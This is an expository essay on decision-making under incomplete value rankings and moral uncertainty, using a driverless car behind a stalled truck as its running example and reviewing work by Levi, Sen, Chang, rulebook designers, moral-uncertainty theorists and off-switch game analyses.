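### Choosing without a complete ranking

Someone must still choose from the set, possibly before anybody has ranked its options. Three thinkers have worked out what a rational agent may do in that case.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), denied that a rational agent always has a single ranking of its options. In the chapter *Value Structures*, he treats values as constraints on how an agent may rank things. For example, Jones has borrowed money from Smith and accepts that he must repay it. This commits him to ranking both cash and a cheque above not paying, but leaves the two unranked against each other. Several complete rankings usually fit an agent's commitments. Levi calls an option *admissible* if it is best under at least one permissible ranking,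 and in the chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge* he says that a rational agent should choose only admissible options. When commitments clash, the agent suspends judgement between them and keeps the rankings that each would support. Levi thought that inquiry might later settle the clash. In *Moral Struggle* (1986), he compares our knowledge of good and evil to science, which is incomplete and open to improvement.

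If weightings A and B are both permissible, the car may wait or cross, but it may not straddle, because straddling ranks first under neither weighting. A critic can object that this rules out a compromise reasonable people might choose, since straddling scores at least 4 on every goal, while waiting and crossing each score 0 on one. Levi's rule would allow straddling if ranking options by their worst score were also permissible. But then the verdict depends on which rankings count as permissible, and people who disagree about the truck may disagree about that too.

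Levi also saw that a missing fact can leave an agent with conflicting rankings. In *Uncertainty as a Source of Conflict*, a physician believes that abortion is wrong except to prevent the mother's death or serious physical harm, but does not know whether the mother will die if the pregnancy continues. The physician's values are consistent, but which action they support depends on the prognosis. More evidence about the patient could resolve this case, but would not help a physician who knew the prognosis and was torn between two principles.

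The economist Amartya Sen (1997) reached a more permissive rule in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. He began from the fact that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *maximal* if no alternative is better. The two coincide when the ranking is complete, but an incomplete ranking may have maximal options and no optimal one. Sen held that choosing a maximal option is reasonable in that case.

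Suppose the car ranks one option above another only if weightings A and B both do. Then neither waiting nor crossing ranks above the other. The same is true of straddling and crossing, since straddling scores higher under A (6 to 5.6) but lower under B. Waiting does not rank above straddling either, because straddling scores higher under B. No option is optimal, but waiting, crossing and straddling are all maximal, so Sen's rule permits straddling, the compromise that Levi's rule forbids. Both rules exclude crossing without slowing.

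Sen illustrated the point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which to eat. Either haystack is better than starving, so the donkey should pick one even if it cannot rank them. The car's position is different because deliberating means waiting, and waiting is one of its maximal options, so Sen's rule would never require it to move.

Sen also distinguished two kinds of incomplete ranking. A ranking is *tentatively* incomplete if the agent has not ranked two options yet but might do so with more thought or information. It is *assertively* incomplete if the agent's considered view is that the options cannot be ranked. An operator who has never thought about stalled trucks has a tentatively incomplete ranking, and a question may prompt them to complete it. Asking again is pointless if the operator has concluded that speed and legality cannot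 be ranked here. Sen returned to the subject about twenty years later in *The importance of incompleteness* (2018).

The philosopher Ruth Chang makes the main objection to rules like Sen's. In *Hard Choices* (2017), an essay that shares its title with Levi's book, she argues that one option may be "not worse" than another because the two were compared, or only because they could not be compared. In the second case, she says, "not worse" gives the agent no reason to choose either option, and whatever the agent does is arbitrary. Sen could answer that an agent who must act anyway does better to avoid options that are worse than some other option, which is all his rule requires.

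Chang herself thinks that most hard choices do involve a comparison. Two options are *on a par* if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She thinks of the difference between them as having a size but no direction. A career in law and one in philosophy may be in the same general range of goodness for someone while being good in very different ways. A small improvement to one of them need not make it the better choice, as it would if they were equal. An engineer might try to represent parity by giving each option a range of scores and looking for overlaps, but Chang's earlier paper *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves that such ranges cannot represent it.

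An agent whose options are on a par may *commit* to one or *drift* into one. Committing means putting one's will behind some feature of an option, such as the financial security of a legal career, and Chang holds that this creates a new reason to choose it. An agent drifts when it takes an option without that commitment, perhaps because the option is the easiest. Both are rational. An operator could commit to being a company that never crosses solid lines. It is harder to see how a car could make that commitment on the operator's behalf, and a car that waits because waiting is its default has at most drifted.

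The weakest link is the argument that options on a par are comparable at all. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. If one small step cannot turn comparable people into incomparable ones, he is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this works like the heap puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap", in which case many harmless steps can lead to a false conclusion. *Parity and Comparability* raises a concern about the same part of the argument. Others go further and say vagueness explains every supposed case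 of incomparable options. If they are right, it is indeterminate which of the two careers is better, and no fourth relation is needed.

None of these accounts requires an agent to consult anyone. Levi, Sen and Chang mostly describe people choosing by their own values, who may just pick an option. The car's choices cost the operator money and put the operator's licence at risk, so the reason to escalate must come from whose choice it is, since the lack of a ranking is not itself a reason.

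### Conflicts among constraints at sea

In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) ask what an autonomous agent must know to handle a conflict that nobody anticipated between its constraints, which they define as laws, orders, norms and goals. They sort conflicts by cause.

| Category | Type | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability | Infeasibility | Two constraints directly contradict each other |
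| | Incommensurability | The constraints rest on values with no common unit |
| Mutual exclusivity | Resource contention | Required actions compete for the same time or space |
| | Causal preclusion | Satisfying one constraint makes another impossible to satisfy |
| Uncertainty | Epistemic | The agent lacks knowledge about the world |
| | Probabilistic | The world is random, so the agent cannot determine the outcome |

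Uncertainty is thus one of the taxonomy's three categories of conflict, covering cases where missing knowledge causes or worsens a conflict. The shape on the road and the stalled truck both fit in the taxonomy, but in different rows. (The taxonomy also uses "epistemic" more broadly than is usual in machine learning, so the term would cover a photograph too dark to interpret, which machine learning researchers would call aleatoric.) The truck fits best under mutual exclusivity, since its two rules are coherent and clash only because the lane is blocked, but weighing speed against legality may raise incommensurability too. Jones and colleagues allow for several types in one situation. They have no separate row for a principal who hasn't yet decided how to weigh the goals, which is one of the most common reasons to ask.

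In one simulation by Jones and colleagues, an autonomous ship has urgent orders to return to base. Twenty nautical miles from port, it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere between 25 and 35 miles from port. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still get home, so it can't safely reach a sailor in the farther half of that range. The researchers ran 1,000 such scenarios, varying the importance of the rescue relative to the return and the safety margin on fuel. With the most cautious margin, the ship rescued fewer sailors whatever the relative importance. The fuel margin, which was meant to deal with uncertainty, had largely overridden the importance setting, which was meant to express values.

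A moderate policy seemed to balance the two goals well, and it was not very sensitive to the exact weighting. But in some runs the ship saw the sailor and then turned for home. Jones and colleagues point out that this violates a widely held norm that anyone who spots a person in the water has a duty to rescue them. They tried another policy, in which the ship stops searching when fuel runs low but always completes the rescue of a sailor it has seen, and it did almost as well on both goals.

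A fixed weight on rescue cannot express this norm, because the importance of the rescue changes when the ship detects the sailor. Jones and colleagues took the norm from earlier research and did not survey anyone about the scenario. The simulation shows that following the norm required little sacrifice under these conditions, but it does not show what the ship should do if the sacrifice were large.

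### Ranking the rules in advance

Designers who can foresee a conflict can settle it before the car leaves the depot. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy did this.

A *rule* in their system is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, and a rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that has to break a rule can therefore still minimize the violation. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a partial order of priority. For any two rules, one may rank higher, they may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave their order unspecified.

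Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before hitting an obstacle but could swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. If avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, the car swerves.

In another example, which is more like the stalled truck case, an obstacle partly blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths. A 1 marks a violation.

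| Path | Stays blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a. Stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b. Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c. Cross the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d. Cross by a longer route | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rulebook ranks "don't stay blocked" highest and "keep the path short" lowest, but it does not rank keeping to the lane against keeping clear of the obstacle. Under this ranking, path *a* is the worst and *c* beats *d*, but *b* and *c* are incomparable. The car takes *b* if the designers rank lane keeping above clearance, and *c* if they do the reverse.

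A truck that fills the lane rules out *b*, so the car should cross, because "don't stay blocked" outranks lane keeping. If the designers ranked those two rules the other way, the car should wait. Either ranking settles the case without the designers having to assign weights to the rules.

Censi and colleagues present unranked pairs of rules as useful because they let the implementation choose details that nobody cares about. But a rulebook marks a pair the same way whether the designers don't care, haven't decided or believe that no ranking exists. Developers then fill the gaps until the order is complete, so the car never has to handle an unranked pair, and whoever filled the gap has in effect decided the conflict. Censi and colleagues think engineers should not have this power over the rules that matter most, and want national or global regulations to fix those priorities after a public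 debate. They put human safety at the top and call the order of everything else open for discussion. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Twelve groups form only 66 pairs to argue over, compared with 19,900 for 200 separate rules.

Ranking two rules equally does not settle a trade-off between them either. If a car can improve on one rule only by doing worse on the other, the outcomes remain incomparable until the designers merge the rules into one, for example by adding them with a coefficient that weights one against the other.

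Strict priority has the opposite fault, because a tiny difference on a high rule outweighs any difference lower down. Waiting behind the truck scores 10 on safety and crossing scores 9. If safety comes first, the car waits because of that one point, even on a road with no line. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold, which someone has to choose, and counting any risk below it as zero. Two paths that are both safe enough then tie on safety, and the choice between them depends on the lower rules.

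*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) adapts rulebooks to driving when other road users' actions are uncertain. Each rule gets its own measure of risk, such as the average violation or the average over the worst 10% of cases. These measures handle uncertainty about the facts, and the order of the rules handles conflict between goals, so a designer can revise either without changing the other. The designer can still leave two rules unranked.

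Some conflicts arise under a single rule. In another of Jones and colleagues' scenarios, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the patrol ship can reach only one. All four have the same claim under the same standing order, so ranking the orders does not help. Choosing among them requires other information, such as how likely the patrol ship is to arrive in time.

One ranking may also not suit every trip. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, notes that an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. Another way to handle special cases is to write exceptions into the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a ban on crossing solid lines with an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. The exception removes the conflict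 by letting the car cross, but the car now has to determine whether the vehicle ahead has stalled or is only waiting for a light to change.

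## Whether value conflict is one more kind of uncertainty

A ranking of the rules settles the stalled-truck case only if someone has supplied one. If nobody has, the car might treat the missing ranking as another uncertainty. It can detect what is on the road, but it cannot determine whether weighting A or weighting B is correct. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about which moral view or weighting of values is correct. If every value conflict is moral uncertainty, the car can assign probabilities to the weightings, as it did to the box and the person, and needs no separate method for conflicts.

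### One calculation for both cases

Suppose the car considers A and B equally likely to be correct.

| | Total if A is correct (0.5) | Total if B is correct (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Cross | 5.6 | 8.7 | 7.15 |

The car should cross. If it knew for certain which weighting is correct, it would wait under A and cross under B, for an average of 8.35 points. It can therefore calculate that asking for a ruling would gain up to 1.2 points, minus any points lost to the delay.

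MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule in *Moral Uncertainty*, where they call it *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. The agent multiplies it by its *credence* in the theory, which is its confidence that the theory is true, and adds up the results for all the theories it takes seriously. In one of their examples, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

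A simpler rule would be to follow whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that this ignores how much is at stake. In their example, Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it matters a great deal. One of her options is fine if chimpanzees don't matter and extremely wrong if they do, and another is the reverse. A third option, a compromise, is slightly wrong either way. It seems sensible, even though Susan is certain that it is not the best option.

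The most direct argument MacAskill and colleagues give for treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that she should not eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. MacAskill and colleagues find it bizarre that she should have to investigate which it is before deciding what to eat.

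That is convincing if Sophie has to order now. If she has time to ask someone, the source of her doubt matters, because a zoologist may know what chickens experience but has no special knowledge of what makes something a person.

For the truck, the calculation depends on four premises:

1. There is a correct weighting.
2. The car can assign probabilities to the candidates.
3. The scores under different weightings are on the same scale.
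4. Asking someone provides evidence about which weighting is correct.

The equivalent premises are easy to accept for the shape on the road. The object is either a box or a person, the car has a probability for each, the same operator has scored both outcomes, and a closer look provides evidence of which it is.

### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about

The "correct" weighting could mean the morally right one or the one the operator wants. If it means the one the operator wants, the first premise holds if the operator already has a policy, but not if the operator has never considered the matter. The car could still try to predict what the operator would decide, but a 60% chance that the operator will say "cross" does not mean crossing is 60% likely to be right.

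If the options are incomparable, no weighting is correct. MacAskill and colleagues allow for moral theories that leave some options unranked. They acknowledge that no set of scores can represent such a theory, so an agent that accepts one has no scores to average. They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness only where the expectation is well defined.

The second premise faces a different objection. Moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise, so it seems odd to say that one has a 50% chance of being true. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for the bet. This reply conflicts with standard probability theory, which gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. MacAskill and colleagues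 leave that problem for another time, but point out that it also arises for anyone who is unsure about mathematics.

Engineers also need a source for the credences they assign to moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest using the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, used a survey of philosophers. In it, 32% favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, 31% favoured deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Because these shares were close, Takeshita and colleagues weighted the three theories equally. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, take a credence to represent the share of a population that supports a theory.

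If 60% of a city's residents favour weighting B, giving it a weight of 0.6 may be a fair way to divide influence among people who disagree, but 0.6 is not the probability that B is right. An engineer can test the 5% chance that a person is present against experience, but cannot test the 0.6 that way.

### Whether moral uncertainty changes what one ought to do

Some philosophers accept that people are often unsure what is right but deny that this changes what they ought to do. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, compares two people who each see a 10% chance of doing something gravely wrong. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting. She is 90% sure that the range is empty, but a cleaner may be behind the targets, so she should not shoot.

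Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He knows all the relevant facts about Sue and about driving, but he has lately heard speeches claiming that it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive, and he gives that view a 10% chance of being right. If the wrong is grave enough, he would maximise expected choiceworthiness by breaking his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal.

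Harman's main argument is that if moral beliefs determined what people ought to do, someone certain of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Max works for a Mafia family and kills innocent people because he sincerely believes loyalty requires it. Harman thinks he is clearly to blame. Anne, by contrast, gives her sick husband poison that she has every reason to believe is a cure. She is not to blame, because she did not know what was in the bottle. On Harman's view, what people should do usually depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral theory is actually true.

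In *Does mite make right?*, Hedden (2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Some facts cannot be known even in principle, and innocent ignorance of them is an excuse, but moral truths can in principle be known, and ignorance of them is arguably no excuse.

Brian Weatherson objects that people who hedge between moral views care about rightness as such, which he considers a bad motive. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, argues that hedging doesn't require this motive, that the motive isn't bad, and that the quality of people's motives doesn't settle what they should do. In reply to Harman, Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, proposes using the probabilities that the evidence supports instead of the ones people hold. Max's evidence presumably doesn't support certainty about killing for the family,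 so the theory need not excuse him. This reply is weaker if people can weigh moral arguments carefully and still reach Max's conclusion, which Harman thinks is possible.

This dispute matters less for the car than one might expect. Uncertainty about which weighting the operator wants is uncertainty about a fact concerning the operator, and on Harman's view such facts can matter. The dispute does affect a company that programs credences in moral theories into its cars. If Harman is right, the company could not excuse a wrong by showing that the car's action followed from those credences.

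Harman also describes a case in which moral advice conveys a fact. Betsy can press a button but doesn't know what it does. An adviser whose moral views she knows to be sound is 90% sure that she is required to press it and that not pressing it would be only a minor wrong. The adviser is 10% sure that pressing it is gravely wrong. Betsy can infer that the button might kill someone, so she should not press it. Similarly, a remote assistant who tells the car "don't cross" may be ranking legality above speed or may have seen a bus coming.

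### Putting the scores on one scale

The third premise causes the most trouble in practice. If an engineer multiplies every score under weighting A by 3, waiting scores 24 and crossing 16.8. Waiting still scores higher under A, and the ratio between the two scores is the same. But the averages are now 14 for waiting and 12.75 for crossing, so the car should wait. Any multiplier above about 1.96 has this effect.

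Both weightings add up to 1 by convention, but this does not make the scores comparable. A regulator who holds A may consider a needless traffic violation far more serious than a passenger who holds B considers a delay. Tripling A's scores has the same effect on the choice as raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.75, so no one can tell from the car's behaviour alone which of the two an engineer has done.

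Moral theories have the same problem on a larger scale. A theory of rights may forbid killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, requires it. It is unclear which theory puts more at stake. Some theories only rank acts. Under such a theory, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than telling the truth, but not by any definite amount. MacAskill and colleagues report that Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal" to the whole project and that John Broome called it "devastating".

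One remedy is *variance normalisation*, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance. MacAskill and colleagues support it for theories that measure how much better one option is than another but share no common scale. With only two options, waiting becomes +1 and crossing -1 under A, and the reverse under B. This removes all information about the stakes, so the car follows the more probable weighting. If A has a probability of 0.55, the car waits.

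Suppose the car can also cross without slowing first, which is dominated by the original crossing option. The rescaled averages are then about 0.11 for waiting and 0.27 for the original crossing option, so the car crosses. Adding an option that no sensible driver would take has reversed the decision, because it changed the spread of both sets of scores.

Ecoffet and Lehman observed this in agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Their simulations used versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, and the deontological theory counted mainly harm that the agent itself caused. Adding a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people made the agent stop diverting the trolley in many cases, even though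 it never chose doomsday.

Another remedy is voting, and for theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule. In one version, an option gains a point for each option ranked below it and loses a point for each one ranked above it, and the agent weights the points by its credence in each theory. If A and B are equally likely, crossing wins among the four options in the earlier table, but only because it ranks above crossing without slowing under both A and B. If crossing without slowing is removed, waiting, crossing and straddling tie. Borda scores also don't reflect how large the differences between options are.

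In the *moral parliament* that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates bargain. They can trade concessions on minor matters for concessions on major ones, so nobody has to compare the theories' scores directly. But the outcome may depend on the bargaining rules, which someone has to choose.

Ecoffet and Lehman built a related method called Nash voting, in which a separate learning program represents each theory and has a limited number of votes to cast for or against actions. The doomsday option did not affect the result. But in a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because saving votes had no benefit. When the agent faced two problems in a row, the programs began to save votes for higher-stakes decisions.

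Nash voting also had trouble with compromise in another version of the problem, where *X* is the number of people on the main track.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man onto the track | -1 | -4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | -2 | -1 |
| Do nothing | -*X* | 0 |

If *X* is 10 and the theories are equally likely, plain averaging favours diverting the trolley (-1.5) over pushing the man (-2.5) or doing nothing (-5). Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, because diverting was neither theory's first choice. Variance normalisation did choose diverting as the compromise.

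Better engineering will not remove every such defect. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no deterministic voting rule can meet three reasonable conditions at once: following unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options, and not simply obeying one voter. A designer therefore has to choose which defect to accept, and that choice can determine whether the car crosses the line.

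### When an unlikely theory decides everything

Even on a common scale, a theory that the agent is almost certain is false can determine its choice if the theory treats the stakes as enormous. This is the problem of *fanaticism*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are trapped behind the closed door on the left.

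| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | -1 | -10,000 | -100.99 |
| Right room | -2 | -1,000 | -11.98 |

Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. Under the deontological theory, the duty to help the person in plain sight is close to absolute. The robot goes right, as it would for any credence in deontology above about 1 in 9,000.

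Whether a small credence in a moral view should change what someone does depends on how small it is and how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues consider Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They estimate that keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as serious a mistake as giving it away if he is wrong. Someone who gives his view a 10% chance should therefore donate. They doubt that it is a hundred times as serious, so someone who gives his view less than a 1% chance may reasonably keep the money.

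Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be, and propose two alternatives. One discards the most extreme evaluations before averaging. The other picks the option with the highest median evaluation, weighting each theory by its credence. Under the median rule, the robot goes to the left room. With only two theories, however, this rule always follows the one with more than half the credence, so the robot again acts on its favourite theory regardless of the stakes.

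The median is the wrong rule for the shape on the road. Because the object is probably a box, driving on has a median score of 0, against -10 for stopping, so the car would drive on even though the small chance of a terrible result ought to make it stop. An engineer who uses the median for moral theories and expected value for facts no longer has a single calculation for both. Using expected value throughout keeps a single calculation but accepts fanaticism. A defender can reply that tiny probabilities of enormous losses also distort decisions under factual uncertainty, but that does not solve the problem in either case.

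### Confidence mistaken for value

With learning systems, it is also easy to confuse a model's confidence with how much something matters. Takeshita and colleagues trained three language models, one for each family of moral theories, and combined their outputs using a version of expected choiceworthiness. The deontology model estimated the probability that an action is permissible, and they used this number as the action's choiceworthiness. If the model assigned a 99% probability of being wrong to both a white lie and a murder, the two would get the same score. They reported that the combined judgements agreed to some extent with common-sense morality, but an evaluation of mostly everyday cases could produce that result without exposing this flaw.

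Szabo and Modgil adjust an agent's moral credences to its circumstances. In their example, the firefighting robot is in a hospital in a country under military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin and the other an unconscious patient. Saving the insulin will save more lives if the blockade lasts, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. They therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism to about a tenth when the robot evaluates the insulin room, and leave it unchanged for the patient's room.

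Adjusting the theories' weights separately for each option can lead the agent to choose an option that ranks below another under every theory. Suppose two theories have equal weight. Option A scores 10 under the first theory and 2 under the second, while option B scores 9 and 1. A ranks higher under both theories, and its average is 6, compared with 5 for B. If the first theory's weight is cut to a tenth of its original value for A only, A's weighted average drops to about 2.7 and the agent picks B.

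Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the method also counts doubt about facts, such as how long the blockade will last, as doubt about morality. A utilitarian robot could assign probabilities to the blockade's length and calculate the expected number of lives saved while remaining fully utilitarian.

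### Whether asking supplies evidence

The fourth premise is that a person's answer is evidence about the correct weighting. If the car cannot get such evidence, its moral uncertainty makes no difference to what it does. The average of A and B weights speed at 0.4, safety at 0.35 and legality at 0.25. A car certain of this weighting would also get 6 for waiting and 7.15 for crossing.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent can replace uncertainty about its objective with an average over the possible objectives unless it can learn more. They then study a robot that can learn from a human who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

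Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4, and that being switched off is worth 0.

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs at rate *e* | 6 - 10*e* |

Each mistake loses 10 points because the human either blocks a good action or allows a bad one. Deferring beats acting as long as *e* is below 0.4. A human who answers at random errs half the time, which makes deferring worth only 1 point. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, deferring is worth 10 - 10*e*, so acting at once is better if there is any chance of error. The paper gives the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

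A fixed error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is σ²*s* - |μ|*c*, where *s* measures how quickly the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows, provided the human is more likely to allow actions of higher value.

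Designers should not make the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful. Asking also carries a penalty, and if that penalty is 1 point in the example above, the human's error rate has to be below 0.3 for asking to be worthwhile.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had a simulated robot learn a human's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons, and repeated this 1,000 times. The robot never deferred when it kept only its best estimate of what the human wanted, but sometimes did when it also tracked how uncertain that estimate was. Similarly, a car whose software stores only the average weighting has no reason to ask about that weighting.

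These calculations, including the limit on the error rate, don't depend on why the action might be worth -10. The robot might want to drive over a shape that the human can see is a person, or to cross a solid line without knowing that the human objects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote mainly about the human's wishes, but they note that even a robot that knew those wishes perfectly could cause a disaster if it lacked a fact that the human had. The off-switch game therefore treats the two kinds of doubt as one when the robot decides whether to defer.

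It can do so because it assumes that the human has settled wishes. The human may be unable to write them down and may act on them imperfectly, but a definite number describes how good the action is for them. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human with several competing goals and no way to combine them. If this human makes no mistakes, no alternative is better on every goal than deferring to them. But when one action is better on one goal and worse on another, the robot may be unable to rank deferring against acting.

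An operator who has not decided how to rank speed against legality is in this position. There is no right answer for them to miss, so the error rate *e* has no meaning. The car may still have to obey their ruling because they have authority over it, but the ruling would create a policy rather than provide evidence of an existing one.

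## Tests that tell the two apart, and cases that defeat them

A car's software may show the same low confidence whether it cannot identify an object or has no ranking between speed and legality. An engineer can use three procedures to tell which problem it has. All three give clear results for the shape on the road and the stalled truck, but they fail in some other cases.

### Suppose every fact were known

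The simplest procedure is to imagine that the agent has no factual questions left.

1. List the open factual questions that bear on the choice.
2. Go through the possible answers, one combination at a time.
3. For each combination, find the best action under every acceptable weighting.
4. If the weightings always agree, the agent lacks only facts. If they disagree for some combination, there is a value conflict that no sensor can remove.

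The car doesn't know whether the shape is a box or a person. Under every acceptable weighting, it should drive over a box and stop for a person, so it only needs to find out which one the shape is. When the car is behind the stalled truck with a clear view, it has nothing left to find out, but weightings A and B still lead to different choices.

The test also separates two examples from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. Penny, a poker player who suspects a bluff, would have no doubt left if she saw her opponent's cards. Ginny, who is unsure whether animals have moral status, could know everything about a chicken's life and still not know whether to order chicken.

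*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) turns a similar idea into a protocol for two cars that get in each other's way. Car A plans to pull out around an obstacle on a two-lane highway while car B approaches from behind in the other lane. The cars first share what they have observed, then what they plan to do, then their goals. They negotiate over which goals to give up only if these steps don't resolve the conflict.

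In one of the examples, A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that B is slow. A would rather pull out behind B if B is fast and in front of B if B is slow, so no plan suits both possibilities. B reports that it is fast, and A resolves the conflict by trusting this report over its own sensors. In another example, both cars want to go fast and A wants to change lanes at once. No exchange of information can satisfy them both. A gives way because B is already in the fast lane.

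Damm and colleagues chose this order because each step requires the cars to cooperate more and share more information about themselves. The final step assumes a function that assigns a value to every combination of goals. The protocol can therefore detect a value conflict, but the values used to resolve it have to come from outside the protocol.

### Change one thing at a time

The engineer can also vary one input at a time, first the facts and then the weighting, while holding the other fixed, and record which changes alter the best action.

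| | Change the facts | Change the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| The shape | Box: drive on. Person: stop | No change in either state |
| The truck, with a clear view | No open fact alters the choice | A: wait. B: cross |
| The truck, hiding the oncoming lane | Under A: wait either way. Under B: cross if the lane is empty, wait if a bus is coming | Empty lane: A waits, B crosses. Bus: both wait |

This requires no probabilities and shows how facts and weightings interact. In the bottom row, what is in the lane matters only to someone who holds B, and the choice between A and B matters only if the lane is empty.

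The result depends on which changes the engineer allows. A weighting that gave safety no weight would have the car drive over a person, and the shape would then count as a value conflict. The engineer has to exclude such weightings beforehand, which is a value judgement, though an easy one here. If the engineer excludes every weighting that favours crossing, the truck stops counting as a value conflict too, and a company that holds B may object.

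### Work out what each answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected score of the agent's best choice once it has an answer, minus the expected score of its best choice without one. For the shape, the calculation is as follows:

1. Without an answer, the car stops and scores -10.
2. If it learns that the object is a box, it drives on and scores 0. If it learns that the object is a person, it stops and scores -10.
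3. Before it has the answer, it expects to score 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × -10 = -0.5.
4. The answer is worth -0.5 - (-10) = 9.5 points.

Learning the exact weighting is worth nothing, as long as every plausible weighting ranks the actions alike in each state and makes hitting a person more than twenty times as bad as a brief stop. The car would stop whatever it learned. As MacAskill and colleagues stress in their chapter on moral information, an answer has value only if it might change what the agent does. (They set aside peace of mind.)

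The truck with a clear view gives the opposite results. No fact would change the choice, so learning one is worth 0. A ruling between A and B is worth the 1.2 points calculated earlier, but that figure depends on the shared scale and rises to 2.35 if the engineer triples the scores under A. The two cases also use different scales, so an operator can't conclude that the shape deserves attention first because 9.5 is more than 1.2.

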